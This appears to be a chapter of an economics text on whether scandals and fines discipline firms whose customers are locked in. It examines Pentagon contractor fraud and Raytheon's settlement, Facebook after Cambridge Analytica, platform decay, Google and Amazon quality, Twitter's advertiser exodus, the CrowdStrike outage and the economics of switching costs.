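Between 2013 and 2017, the Pentagon signed more than 15 million contracts, worth over $334 billion, with firms that had a record of fraud indictments, fines, convictions or settlements. The $334 billion includes honest work, so it is not an estimate of fraud. *Defense Contracting Fraud* (Aftergood, 2019) summarises the Pentagon report to Congress that gives these figures. Over the same period, courts convicted 1,087 defendants, 409 of them businesses, and the government won or settled civil cases worth about $5.9 billion. The Pentagon report names nine firms that the government had suspended or debarred.

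An earlier Pentagon report listed 64 criminal cases for 2000 to 2010, compared with 1,059 in the later one. McLaughlin and Rowe take this as a sign that fraud is growing, but they also note that the later report included cases from navy and air force investigators, which the earlier one apparently did not. The two reports therefore can't show whether fraud is growing.

A firm with more contracts has more opportunities to commit fraud and to make honest mistakes that look like fraud. The table gives figures for checking how far this explains the records of some of the largest contractors. McLaughlin and Rowe took the figures from a misconduct database run by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

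| Contractor | Pentagon contracts in 2018, $ billion | Cases since 1995 | Penalties since 1995, $ million | Cases per $ billion of 2018 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 40.6 | 86 | 768 | 2.1 |
| Boeing | 29.8 | 70 | 1,459 | 2.4 |
| Raytheon | 18.8 | 28 | 490 | 1.5 |
| General Dynamics | 17.5 | 23 | 280 | 1.3 |
| Northrop Grumman | 12.0 | 46 | 920 | 3.8 |
| Huntington Ingalls | 7.3 | 4 | 9 | 0.5 |

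Lockheed and Boeing have the most cases, but not an unusual number for the size of their contracts. Size doesn't explain all the differences between firms, since Northrop had almost three times as many cases per contract dollar as General Dynamics. The comparison is rough because it divides more than two decades of cases by one year of contracts. The database also covers environmental and labour offences, so some of the cases McLaughlin and Rowe count as fraud may not be fraud.

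Some accusations are also weak. Herbert Fenster, an attorney quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1995), said that the vast majority of fraud investigations led nowhere and that companies settled even when innocent, to avoid trouble and publicity. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos note that the government declines to prosecute most whistleblower cases. Only about 7 per cent of the more than 2,100 resolved cases in POGO's database were criminal prosecutions. POGO sees this low share as leniency towards large contractors, but it could also mean that much of the evidence was too weak for a criminal trial.

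Case counts can also understate misconduct. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in 1992 that when Northrop pleaded guilty in one case, prosecutors agreed to drop certain other criminal investigations of the company, and both sides agreed to make no public statement about them.

Karpoff and colleagues found that large firms lose less than small ones after each accusation, and having more contracts doesn't explain this. Whistleblowers and investigators might bring more weak accusations against large firms, which could explain part of the difference, but the researchers adjusted for the type of fraud, which makes this less likely.

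### Can fines do the work instead?

If the Pentagon can't replace a contractor, most of the deterrence has to come from fines, as with PG&E. McLaughlin and Rowe collected 511 cases against 96 contractors between 1995 and 2018 that led to about $13.5 billion in fines, and found little or no relation between a firm's fines and its later fraud. They suggest the fines may be too small to matter.

Their statistical test is too weak to support that conclusion. It covers only 2012 to 2017, and its estimates look tiny partly because they are per dollar of fines. Scaled up, the preferred estimate links a $100 million fine to a fall of 7 percentage points in the chance of fraud. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of 6, so fines might have a large effect or none.

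The test of later behaviour has a worse problem, because it appears to have often matched one company's fraud with another company's fines. It compares fraud with fines and company size up to five years earlier, but the data on size cover only six years. A five-year gap should therefore leave only the observations from 2017, yet the calculation keeps 1,016 of the original 1,021. The study also reports an average fraud rate of 78 per cent, although only 213 of its observations, or 21 per cent, involve fraud.

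Defense contractors' fines are small compared with their contracts. The ten largest contractors paid a combined $7.4 billion in penalties over about 24 years, or roughly $300 million a year, and received $154.8 billion in Pentagon contracts in 2018 alone. Larger fines would strengthen deterrence, but a sole supplier might recover some of the money by asking for a higher price on its next contract. Procurement rules forbid contractors from billing the government for a fine, but they can't easily prevent such price increases.

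### Raytheon's settlement and its next contracts

In October 2024 Raytheon, a subsidiary of the aerospace company RTX, agreed to pay more than $950 million to settle several federal cases. When a large contract has no competing bids, the law generally requires the supplier to disclose its true costs, because the government has no other offer to compare. Raytheon admitted giving the Pentagon false cost information while negotiating two such contracts, one for Patriot air-defence systems and one to operate and maintain a radar. As a result, the Pentagon overpaid by $111 million.

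The total included a $428 million civil settlement, which began with a whistleblower's lawsuit and also covered inflated prices on other contracts. Raytheon also admitted bribing an official in Qatar's air force to win business there. The Justice Department resolved the criminal charges through deferred prosecution agreements, and Raytheon accepted an outside monitor for three years. No agency suspended or debarred it. The total equaled a little over four days of RTX's 2024 sales.

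Raytheon's contracts kept growing. In June 2023, before the settlement, the air force gave it an AMRAAM contract worth $1.15 billion. In the summer of 2025, Raytheon received another AMRAAM contract, worth $3.5 billion, and a $1.7 billion contract for new Patriot radars. RTX's backlog of defence orders rose from $78 billion at the end of 2023 to $93 billion a year later and $107 billion at the end of 2025. These figures include weapons for allied countries, and the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East had increased demand. Raytheon might have won more with a clean record, but any such loss is too small to see in the totals.

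In January 2026 President Trump threatened to end the Pentagon's business with Raytheon. He complained that the company was increasing production too slowly and spending too much on its shareholders, and did not mention the fraud. A month later RTX announced agreements of up to seven years with the Pentagon to make more AMRAAMs, Tomahawks and other missiles.

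## Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

Facebook's users can leave more easily than most of the Pentagon's missile buyers or PG&E's households. They pay nothing, sign no long contract and can delete an account in a few minutes. Yet the number of users kept growing after March 2018, when newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained personal data on tens of millions of them. Users may have stayed because anyone who left alone would have lost touch with friends, or because most of them did not much mind what had happened.

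### Why nobody leaves first

Suppose 101 friends all use the same social network, so each has 100 friends on it. Keeping in touch with each friend is worth 30 cents a month to them, whichever network they use. After a privacy scandal, each would pay $10 a month to avoid the network's snooping. A rival network works equally well and doesn't snoop, but nobody uses it yet.

| What happens | Value of contact, $ | Cost of snooping, $ | Net value to each person, $ |
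|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| One person moves alone | 0 | 0 | 0 for that person |
| Everyone moves together | 30 | 0 | 30 |

All 101 would gain $10 a month by moving together, but anyone who moves alone loses $20, so nobody moves. If k of a person's friends have already gone, following them pays when

0.3k > 0.3(100 − k) − 10

which requires at least 34 friends to have left. The people who go before that point lose by it. The network could also raise the cost of its snooping from $10 to $29 without giving any single user a reason to leave. Up to that level, s in the inequality G > p(sV + F) is zero, even though every customer knows about the misconduct and dislikes it.

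Unlike the users in the example, real users can keep their accounts and open them less often. That also costs Facebook money, because it can show them fewer advertisements. A few close friends can also move their conversation to another app without waiting for all their other contacts. A network effect therefore protects the number of accounts better than it protects the time people spend on them.

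### What came out in March 2018

On 17 March 2018, the *Observer* and the *New York Times* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had acquired Facebook data without users' knowledge. The data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist who ran a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed it, but Facebook's rules at the time also let such apps collect information about users' friends, so the company later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected.

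Facebook had known about the transfer since 2015. It had asked Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data, but had not told the people concerned. Most of them had never opened the quiz, though nearly all had a Facebook account that they could close. (Facebook also collected some data about people who had never signed up, and who had no account to close.)

### Users and revenue

The company's annual reports give average daily users in December and monthly users at the end of the year. Each cell in the first four rows shows daily users, then monthly users, in millions.

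| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 184 / 239 | 186 / 242 | 190 / 248 |
| Europe | 277 / 370 | 282 / 381 | 294 / 394 |
| Elsewhere | 940 / 1,520 | 1,055 / 1,697 | 1,173 / 1,856 |
| World | 1,401 / 2,129 | 1,523 / 2,320 | 1,657 / 2,498 |
| Revenue, $ billion | 40.7 | 55.8 | 70.7 |
| Net profit, $ billion | 15.9 | 22.1 | 18.5 |

Nearly all of Facebook's growth in daily users in 2018 came from outside North America and Europe. In the United States and Canada, where Facebook earned far more per user than anywhere else, the number of daily users hardly changed for a year. In Europe it fell from 282 million in early 2018 to 278 million that autumn before recovering.

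The scandal may not explain this stagnation, since the number of daily users in North America had already fallen by a million in the last quarter of 2017. Facebook had by then signed up most of the people there who were likely to join. The company blamed the European dip on the EU's new privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. The scandal may have contributed in both regions, but the user totals can't show how much, and they don't capture reduced use by people who kept their accounts.

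Facebook also gained advertisers, counting about 6 million active ones in late 2017 and about 8 million by early 2020. Its revenue has since grown much further. Meta, as the parent company has been called since 2021, earned $161 billion from advertising in 2024, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the Federal Trade Commission's monopoly case against the company. Facebook alone had more than 3 billion monthly users by 2025.

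### What the scandal did cost

The Cambridge Analytica scandal caused the largest drop in the history of Meta's regular user surveys, which ask whether Facebook cares about its users and whether it is good for the world. But according to the same court opinion, one internal study found that such sentiment had no significant and consistent effect on how often people posted, commented or clicked "like", or on advertising revenue.

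The hashtag #DeleteFacebook spread within days of the scandal, and WhatsApp co-founder Brian Acton, who had become a billionaire by selling the company to Facebook, joined in. A Pew Research Center survey of American adults in May and June 2018 found that 42 per cent of Facebook users had taken a break of several weeks or more in the past year. About a quarter had deleted the app from their phones, and just over half had changed their privacy settings. The breaks could have happened before the scandal or for other reasons. Still, many users took these easier steps, while few seem to have closed their accounts for good.

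Facebook's shares fell by about 18 per cent in the ten days after the first reports and recovered by early May. They fell more sharply on 26 July, losing 19 per cent, or about $119 billion, in a single day, just after the company warned that revenue growth would slow and profit margins would shrink for several years. Managers gave several reasons, including exchange rates, promotion of a new format that carried fewer advertisements, and more privacy choices for users. They also planned to spend heavily on security and on staff to review posts.

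Part of the $119 billion loss in market value in July 2018 looks like a delayed cost of the scandals, since Facebook was spending money to repair its position with users and legislators. But much of the loss came from investors lowering their expectations of growth, so the full amount should not be counted as a reputational penalty. The shares passed their July 2018 peak in January 2020.

In July 2019, the Federal Trade Commission imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook for breaking an earlier privacy agreement. This was by far the Commission's largest penalty for a privacy violation up to then, and it covered other conduct as well as the Cambridge Analytica affair. Facebook also had to create a privacy committee on its board and accept outside assessments. A court approved the settlement in 2020. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta has since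 argued that only that court, not the Commission, has authority over the settlement.

Facebook's shares rose by almost 2 per cent on 12 July 2019, when the press reported that the penalty would be $5 billion. The company had told investors in April to expect between $3 billion and $5 billion, so they had already allowed for most of it. They may also have been relieved that the Commission had not restricted how Facebook used data. The penalty imposed by the state was less than a month of that year's revenue, but it is easily the largest cost that can be traced to Facebook's privacy failures with any confidence.

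### The customers who pay

Advertisers pay Facebook, bidding against one another for places in each user's feed. A user's departure therefore hurts the company only by reducing the number of places it can sell. Advertisers might be able to discipline Facebook more directly, and many tried to in July 2020.

Civil rights groups, including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP, thought Facebook tolerated hate speech and asked companies to stop advertising on it in July 2020. More than 1,000 companies joined, among them Unilever, Coca-Cola, Starbucks and Ford. Facebook's shares fell 8 per cent on the day Unilever announced its decision. But the company's third-quarter revenue was $21.5 billion, 22 per cent more than a year earlier.

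The boycotters were famous but bought a small share of Facebook's advertising. Facebook had more than 9 million advertisers, and the 100 largest supplied 16 per cent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2020. Facebook also sold its ad space by auction, so when Coca-Cola stopped bidding for a place in someone's feed, another advertiser could buy it, perhaps for slightly less. An advertiser that stayed away gave its competitors cheaper access to its customers. The pandemic was also pushing small businesses to sell online, so it is hard to say what Facebook would have earned without the boycott.

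The campaign got Facebook to ban a wider range of hateful advertisements and to agree to label some rule-breaking posts by politicians. In Hirschman's terms, the advertisers' temporary exit worked mainly as voice, a forceful protest meant to change the company's behavior.

### Paying people to leave

Continued use of a service doesn't show whether people are glad it exists. Two sets of experiments investigated this by offering people money to give up social media.

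For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users in the autumn of 2018, about six months after the scandal. They asked how much each person would need to be paid to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. They then paid $102 to a randomly chosen group of the 61 per cent who would accept less than that to deactivate before the midterm elections, and compared this group with the others in that 61 per cent.

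Those who left gained about an hour a day. They spent less time online overall, watched more television alone and saw more of their friends and family. They also knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported slightly greater well-being. They could return after four weeks, but several weeks later they still used Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group. They asked for less money to give it up again.

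The $100 is evidence that users got something from Facebook and didn't stay only because they were trapped. But each user was naming a price for leaving alone, so the sum includes compensation for losing touch with friends who stayed. People who had left also used Facebook less after they came back, even though their friends were still there. This suggests that habit, as well as friends, had kept people on Facebook, and that some had overestimated how much they would miss it.

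To separate a platform's value from the harm of being left out, researchers have to ask users about everyone leaving at once. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2023) did this with more than 1,000 American college students who used TikTok, Instagram or neither. Students first said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They then said how much they would need to be paid, or would pay, to have all participating students at their university deactivate together. Some choices had real consequences, which gave the students a reason to answer honestly.

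| Average valuation by users, $ for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | 59 | 47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone, themselves included, to leave | 28 | 10 |

Students were on average $28 worse off than they would have been if nobody had TikTok, although the usual way of measuring a product's worth to its users, which uses only the first row, would show a benefit of $59 per student. Leaving alone would have put them $87 below a world without the app (59 + 28), and for Instagram the figure is $57. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026), which compares this finding with a related trap in what people post, describes people who join for this reason as avoiding exclusion, a loss that a coordinated exit would remove. About 64 per cent of TikTok's active users and 48 per cent of Instagram's were worse off because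 the platform existed.

This is good evidence that people can use a platform every day while wishing it didn't exist. The trap may be weaker outside universities, where fewer people share one social circle. The students may also have found it hard to imagine a campus without Instagram. The experiment did not cover Facebook, and it did not test whether the students objected to a company's conduct or only to the hours they lost.

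### Perhaps they did not care

The simplest objection to the lock-in account is that users stayed because the breach did not matter much to them. It did not lead to theft from their bank accounts, as the Equifax breach might have. The 87 million affected users lost some privacy to a consultancy whose influence on voters was doubtful, and they may have thought other apps were no safer.

A version of this dispute came before Judge James Boasberg in the Commission's monopoly case, which began in 2020 and sought to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The Commission argued that users had grown less satisfied with Meta but had not used its apps less, so they must lack alternatives. Boasberg disagreed, comparing the surveys of user sentiment to asking people how they feel about Exxon Mobil, which would reveal little about the quality of its oil. He thought the surveys mostly reflected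 the tone of news coverage. Sentiment had improved, for instance, when Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, promised much of his wealth to charity.

Boasberg also found that users had alternatives to Meta's apps. He ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025 (Skadden, *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge*, 2025) because it competes with TikTok and YouTube. Counting both, Meta had about 30 per cent of the time Americans spent on such apps. Without YouTube, the Commission's expert estimated Meta's share at 54 per cent, still below the level at which courts usually find a monopoly.

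He relied most on an experiment by John List, an economist working for Meta. List tracked 6,000 people's phones and paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Those who were paid cut their time by about two-thirds. People paid to avoid Facebook moved more of that time to YouTube than to any other app, with Instagram second and TikTok third. India's 2020 ban on TikTok gave evidence of switching in the other direction, from TikTok to Facebook. Nine months later, Indians were spending over 60 per cent more time on Facebook, while time in a comparison group of countries had not changed.

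These findings show that people will swap time on Facebook for time on TikTok, but they are weaker evidence about whether a user could have left in March 2018. Boasberg ruled on the market as it stood in 2025, and allowed that apps for keeping up with friends may have been a separate market when the Commission sued. TikTok reached the United States only in 2018. Instagram, the closest substitute for Facebook once List adjusted for how much people already used each app, belonged to the same company, so users who moved there did not punish it. The judge also acknowledged that there was no direct test of whether Meta could profitably make its apps somewhat worse.

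The Commission has appealed, arguing that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the suit began (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). Meta replied in August 2026 that the test is whether it has a monopoly now, and in October the Commission was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the case, as MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports.

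### Telling indifference from lock-in

Stable user numbers, even alongside a fall in trust, could mean either that network effects held back angry users or that users were indifferent. The two explanations make different predictions about users who could leave more easily. If network effects were holding people back, users with few friends on Facebook should have left in greater numbers after March 2018 than those with hundreds. If users were indifferent, the number of friends should have made little difference to the scandal's effect. An experiment like that of Bursztyn and colleagues, run on Facebook users before and after the revelations, would have been a better test, because a scandal that people cared about should have raised the amount they would pay for everyone to leave.

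TikTok's growth showed that many Facebook users could evidently shift a good part of their time elsewhere when they found something more entertaining. As TikTok spread, young American adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter, and Meta estimated in 2021 that Facebook users who had downloaded TikTok used Facebook 17 to 26 per cent less because of it. None of the privacy scandals had a comparable effect, which suggests that most users cared fairly little about privacy. But the comparison understates how much some of them cared, because a new video app can entertain people from the first day, while a more private copy of Facebook would have been of little use until other people joined.

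Friends' posts are now a smaller part of how people use Facebook. By January 2025 Americans spent 17 per cent of their time there looking at them, and most of the rest went on videos and other material from strangers. Someone who opens Facebook for the videos can watch similar ones on TikTok or YouTube without persuading friends to switch too. If these users kept watching as much after another privacy scandal the size of Cambridge Analytica, indifference would be a much more likely explanation than it was in 2018.

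## Falling quality once users are locked in

A customer who would stay with a firm through a privacy scandal will probably also stay if its product gets a little worse. Lock-in lets a firm neglect its customers as well as deceive them, and neglect is less risky because it is usually legal. Economists had worked out much of this reasoning before social media existed.

### Bargains first, neglect later

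Locked-in customers are profitable, so firms compete hard to sign them up. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys the research on this pattern, in which firms first attract customers with introductory offers and price wars, then use their power over them.

Suppose two firms offer a service that costs $60 a year to provide and is worth $100 to a customer. After the first year, changing supplier would cost her $30 in time and trouble. In the second year, the rival offers the service at cost, so she would gain $40 from using it, or $10 after subtracting the $30 for switching. Her current supplier can keep her as long as she gains at least $10 by staying. It could raise its price from $60 to $90, or keep the price at $60 and let the service deteriorate until it is worth only $70 to her.

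Suppose also that the worse service earns the supplier an extra $20, because it costs less to run or carries more advertising. Both firms expect this profit, and competition forces them to give it to customers as a first-year discount.

| What happens in the second year | First-year price, $ | Customer's gain, first year, $ | Customer's gain, second year, $ | Total, $ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost, nothing changes | 60 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
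| Supplier raises the price by $30 | 30 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Supplier cuts quality by $30 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 70 |

The price rise costs the customer nothing over the two years, because she has already received the $30 as a discount. The cut in quality leaves her $10 worse off, since she loses $30 and the firm gains only $20. Services that are free to users, such as search engines and social networks, can't easily raise prices, so they are more likely to profit from lock-in by cutting quality, which is wasteful.

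The discount also depends on two well-matched firms competing in the first year. Farrell and Klemperer accept that competition for new customers can be as good as ordinary competition, and sometimes fiercer. But they think lock-in more often weakens competition and favours established firms, and they support policies that make rival products compatible.

In the inequality G > p(sV + F), s is zero for any misconduct that costs this customer less than $30. But the $30 limit applies to her combined losses from misconduct and lower quality. If her supplier has already cut quality by that much, even a minor scandal could make her leave.

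Most firms have old and new customers at the same time, a case that Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) also covers. Suppose a firm must give everyone the same quality. Cutting quality would earn it an extra $20 from each of 100 existing users, or $2,000, but would lose it newcomers worth $40 each. The firm will maintain quality as long as it expects more than 50 newcomers. On this account, quality should start to fall when growth slows, as Facebook's growth did in North America around 2018.

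### Doctorow's account of platform decay

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, applied a similar idea to online platforms and called it "enshittification". *Tiktok's enshittification*, which he published on his site Pluralistic in January 2023, describes how a platform first treats its users well, then exploits them to benefit its business customers, then exploits those customers too, and finally dies.

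Doctorow used Amazon as an example in WNYC Studios' *Enshittification Part 1*. Amazon began by using its shareholders' money to sell goods below cost and subsidise shipping. Once shoppers were used to buying there, sellers had to sell there too, and Amazon could charge them more.

This adds two things to the older theory. A platform locks in two groups, users and sellers, and each helps to keep the other there. It can also change what each user sees, or what each seller pays, from one minute to the next. A car maker has to redesign a car to cut its quality, but a platform can show 1 per cent of its users a slightly worse page and see whether they leave.

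Doctorow (2024), in *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story*, acknowledges that his early writing on the subject dealt mainly with symptoms. To explain why so many platforms got worse at about the same time, he argues that companies always wanted to do this and that four things used to stop them:

- Competition gave users somewhere else to go, until companies bought their rivals.
- Regulators could punish abuses, until the industry became concentrated enough to lobby with one voice.
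- Outsiders could modify a product or connect to it, for example with an ad blocker or cheap printer ink, until copyright law made many such changes illegal.
- Skilled workers were scarce and could refuse to spoil a product they were proud of, until the mass layoffs that began in 2022.

His 2025 book, *Enshittification*, extends the diagnosis beyond technology companies and proposes remedies, including tougher competition law, a right to modify products one owns, and ways to leave a platform without losing contact with people on it. It also puts less weight on the prediction that platforms die. A review in the Australian magazine Overland says the book is about corporations that last long after they have started to rot and are "too big to care" rather than too big to fail.

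### What Google would lose by getting worse

In 2020 Google studied how making its search results significantly worse would affect its income, and concluded that it would not lose search revenue. The study came out in the US government's monopoly case against the company. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled against Google in August 2024, counted it as evidence of monopoly power, because a firm with strong rivals would have to worry about losing users. He also found that Google had raised the price of text advertisements without such worries.

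An internal study that puts the loss near zero is unusually direct evidence about s. But it doesn't show that Google then made its results worse. In the same ruling, Mehta called Google's search engine the best in the industry. Nearly 90 per cent of American searches went through Google in 2020, and about 6 per cent through Microsoft's Bing.

The court in *United States v. Google LLC* found that Google had kept its monopolies through exclusive distribution agreements. Google paid Apple, Samsung and others more than $26 billion in 2021, mostly to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Anyone can change that setting in under a minute, so switching seems very easy.

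Hunt Allcott and several other economists ran an experiment with American desktop users to find out why so few switch from Google. Making Google users choose between search engines raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points, so the effort of changing the setting was not holding most of them back. The researchers also paid some people to use Bing for two weeks. A third wanted to keep using it afterwards because it was better than they had expected. When the researchers changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back.

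Most of Google's users were therefore free to leave, unlike PG&E's customers. Many preferred Google, while others underestimated Bing or paid no attention to which search engine they used. Inattention helps a firm keep its users when quality declines slightly, but probably helps less in a scandal, which might prompt people to try something else.

### Has search become worse?

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tested the common complaint that Google's search results have declined in quality. They wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and ran them on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They collected the top 20 results once in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They looked for pages that exist mainly to earn commission on links to shops (*affiliate links*)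 and for signs of hasty writing, such as repetitive vocabulary.

Such links appeared on 29 per cent of the pages from Google, 42 per cent from Bing and 41 per cent from DuckDuckGo. The figure was 18 per cent for a simple research search engine given the same queries, though it searched an older and smaller collection. Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average and more repetitive text.

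The trend over the year was mixed. Google's ranking changes removed many spam sites, which tended to gradually return until the next change. By the end, its results contained somewhat less of this spam than at the start. Bing's most link-heavy pages started out worse but improved even more. Vocabulary became more repetitive on all the search engines.

Bing had a strong incentive to attract Google's users, yet 23 per cent of the sites that appeared most often in its results were spam, compared with 9 per cent of Google's. Low-quality commercial writing seems to have hurt both search engines, so these findings are hard to explain by lock-in alone. But the study covered only one year of product queries, so it can't show how Google's results compare with those of 2012, or whether Google would have fought spam harder with a stronger rival. It also left out advertisements, which Google controls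 completely.

### Amazon's advertisements and fees

Amazon's advertising revenue grew from $31 billion in 2021 to $56 billion in 2024, mostly from sellers who pay to appear higher in its search results. The data firm Profitero examined 70 search terms in 2020 and 2021 and found an average of about nine sponsored listings on Amazon's first page of results, twice as many as on Walmart's and four times as many as on Target's. One would expect this gap if Amazon's shoppers were less likely to leave, but Walmart and Target had also started selling such ads later.

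The Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023. It alleges that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told executives to accept more irrelevant ads because the ads earned more than Amazon lost by annoying shoppers. If so, Amazon made much the same calculation as Google. Amazon disputes the case, which is due to go to trial in February 2027.

Sellers have fared worse than shoppers. Marketplace Pulse, a research firm, examined a sample of sellers' accounts and found that Amazon took about 35 per cent of their sales in 2016 and about 52 per cent in 2022. Amazon's basic commission stayed at around 15 per cent, so the increase came from fees for advertising, storage and delivery. Sellers would have to pay someone for storage and delivery anyway, so part of the 52 per cent pays for a real service. Advertising is harder to defend, because much of what a seller buys is a position that a rival would otherwise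 have taken.

### Twitter loses its advertisers

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, dismissed most of its staff, restored many banned accounts and later renamed it X. Some users objected to the increase in outages and abuse, and others to Musk's politics.

Many users tried to leave Twitter for Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023), by the computer scientist Jiahui He and colleagues, tracked 136,009 people who opened accounts there and found that many kept using both. People were more likely to move if those they followed had moved. In a Pew Research Center survey in March 2023, 60 per cent of recent American users said they had taken a break from Twitter of several weeks or more in the past year. But in Pew's surveys, the share of American adults who use it fell only from 23 per cent in 2021 to 21 per cent in 2025.

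Advertisers left Twitter much faster than users did. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half, whereas Facebook's revenue had kept growing through the 2020 boycott. Twitter depended more than Facebook on large brands that wanted their advertisements to appear beside respectable content, and less on small businesses that could measure the sales from each advertisement. Leaving was also easier for advertisers than for users because they didn't lose touch with friends when they moved their budgets to Instagram.

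Meta launched Threads, a substitute for Twitter, in July 2023. Anyone with an Instagram account could join in a few taps and automatically follow the same people they followed there, which removed much of the coordination problem that had kept people on Twitter. By January 2026, Threads had about 142 million daily users on phones and X (formerly Twitter) had about 125 million, according to the analytics firm Similarweb, though X still had far more visitors on the web. Twitter had reported 238 million daily users in mid-2022, but it counted them differently. The network effect seems to have delayed users' departure by a few years but not prevented it.

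### CrowdStrike after the outage

Business software customers are locked in mostly by the work of switching, rather than by friends who use the same product. CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon that companies install on every computer they own. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty Falcon update that caused a global outage, according to Channel Dive. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million.

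A customer that wanted to leave could choose Microsoft or SentinelOne, among others. It would have to replace the software on every machine, retrain its security staff, and accept some risk of attack during the change. It would also have to wait for its contract to end or pay for two products at once.

The table shows whether customers left and how their spending changed. *Gross retention* is the share of the previous year's recurring revenue that came from customers who have not left. *Net retention* is what the previous year's customers spend now, as a percentage of what they spent then.

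| End of January | Recurring revenue, $ billion | Annual growth, % | Gross retention, % | Net retention, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.44 | 34 | 98 | 119 |
| 2025 | 4.24 | 23 | 97 | 112 |
| 2026 | 5.25 | 24 | 97 | 115 |

Very few customers left, and CrowdStrike (2025) still reported 97 per cent gross retention the following June. But that figure counts only customers who leave entirely, so a customer that halved its spending would not affect it. Net retention, a more informative measure, fell by seven points in the year of the outage and recovered part of that the following year, with a low of 111 per cent in mid-2025, according to SaaStr's *CrowdStrike Just Had Its Best Quarter Ever*.

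CrowdStrike also offered customers extra products and more flexible contracts to keep them, and expected this to cost about $60 million in revenue over the following six months. This is a reputational penalty in the strict sense, because CrowdStrike had to give customers better terms to keep them. The penalty was small for a company with annual revenue of almost $4 billion. Growth had already been slowing as CrowdStrike got bigger, so the outage explains only some of the fall in growth from 34 to 23 per cent.

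By July 2026, CrowdStrike had $5.84 billion of recurring revenue, 25 per cent more than a year earlier (CrowdStrike, 2026). It has since agreed to buy Zscaler, another security company, for about $43.9 billion in shares (TNOnline, *CrowdStrike reverte prejuízo, supera projeções e anuncia acordo para aquisição de empresa*).

Customers had reasons to stay besides switching costs. The outage was an accident that CrowdStrike admitted within hours, and the software still stopped attacks. Customers might reasonably have expected the company to test its updates more carefully than its rivals did from then on. Gross retention was also 98 per cent before the outage, so very few customers leave in ordinary years.

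### Is decay the rule?

Doctorow chose examples that had got worse, and nobody has tested his sequence on a sample of platforms picked in advance. Some firms with captive customers have behaved differently. Amazon's cloud-computing division says it has cut prices more than 100 times since 2006, even though moving a company's systems to another provider can take years. Falling hardware costs made the cuts easier, and Microsoft and Google were competing for the same new customers. The two-period example predicts that firms will treat customers well when they face such competition.

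Some apparent decline is also the end of a subsidy. Uber lost billions of dollars a year while it charged riders less than their trips cost, and had no full-year operating profit until 2023. Investors were never going to cover part of each fare forever, though riders who remember the old prices may feel cheated. In the example, the increase from $40 in the first year to $60 in the second only brought the customer's price up to the full cost. It was the loss of quality that depended on her being unable to leave. Telling the two apart requires comparing a firm's current offer with what the service costs to provide, rather than with the firm's offer in its cheapest year.

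Quality can also rise in one respect while it falls in another. Amazon Prime cost $79 a year in 2005, or about $118 in 2022 prices, and $139 in 2022. The real price rose by less than a fifth, while members gained faster delivery on far more goods, as well as films and music. A shopper who has to scroll past nine advertisements may still be better off than in 2005.

Some platforms did collapse when they neglected their users. News Corporation bought MySpace for $580 million in 2005 and sold it for about $35 million in 2011, after most of its users had moved to Facebook. Digg, a site where readers voted on news stories, lost much of its audience to Reddit after an unpopular redesign in 2010. These cases fit Doctorow's 2023 version, in which platforms die, better than his book, in which the corporations are long-lived. An account that allows for both outcomes should include a way to predict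 which will occur, and switching-cost theory offers a rough one. Users should leave once the loss of quality exceeds the switching cost, and users of MySpace and Digg could move to Facebook and Reddit, which were already popular.

### Rules that make leaving cheaper

If switching costs cause the trouble, governments can try to reduce them. Telephone numbers are the best-studied case. Since November 2003, American mobile customers have been able to keep their number when they change company. The economist Minjung Park found that prices fell after the change by about 7 per cent for heavy users, 5 per cent for medium users and 1 per cent for light users. This supports the theory, because heavy users probably had the most to lose from a new number. The lower prices also benefited customers who never switched.

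Online services have been harder to open to competition. Since 2018, European law has given people the right to a copy of the data they have provided to a company. Janis Wong and Tristan Henderson made 230 such requests and got their data about three-quarters of the time, in a wide range of file formats. A file of old posts is a useful record, but it doesn't move a user's friends to a new service.

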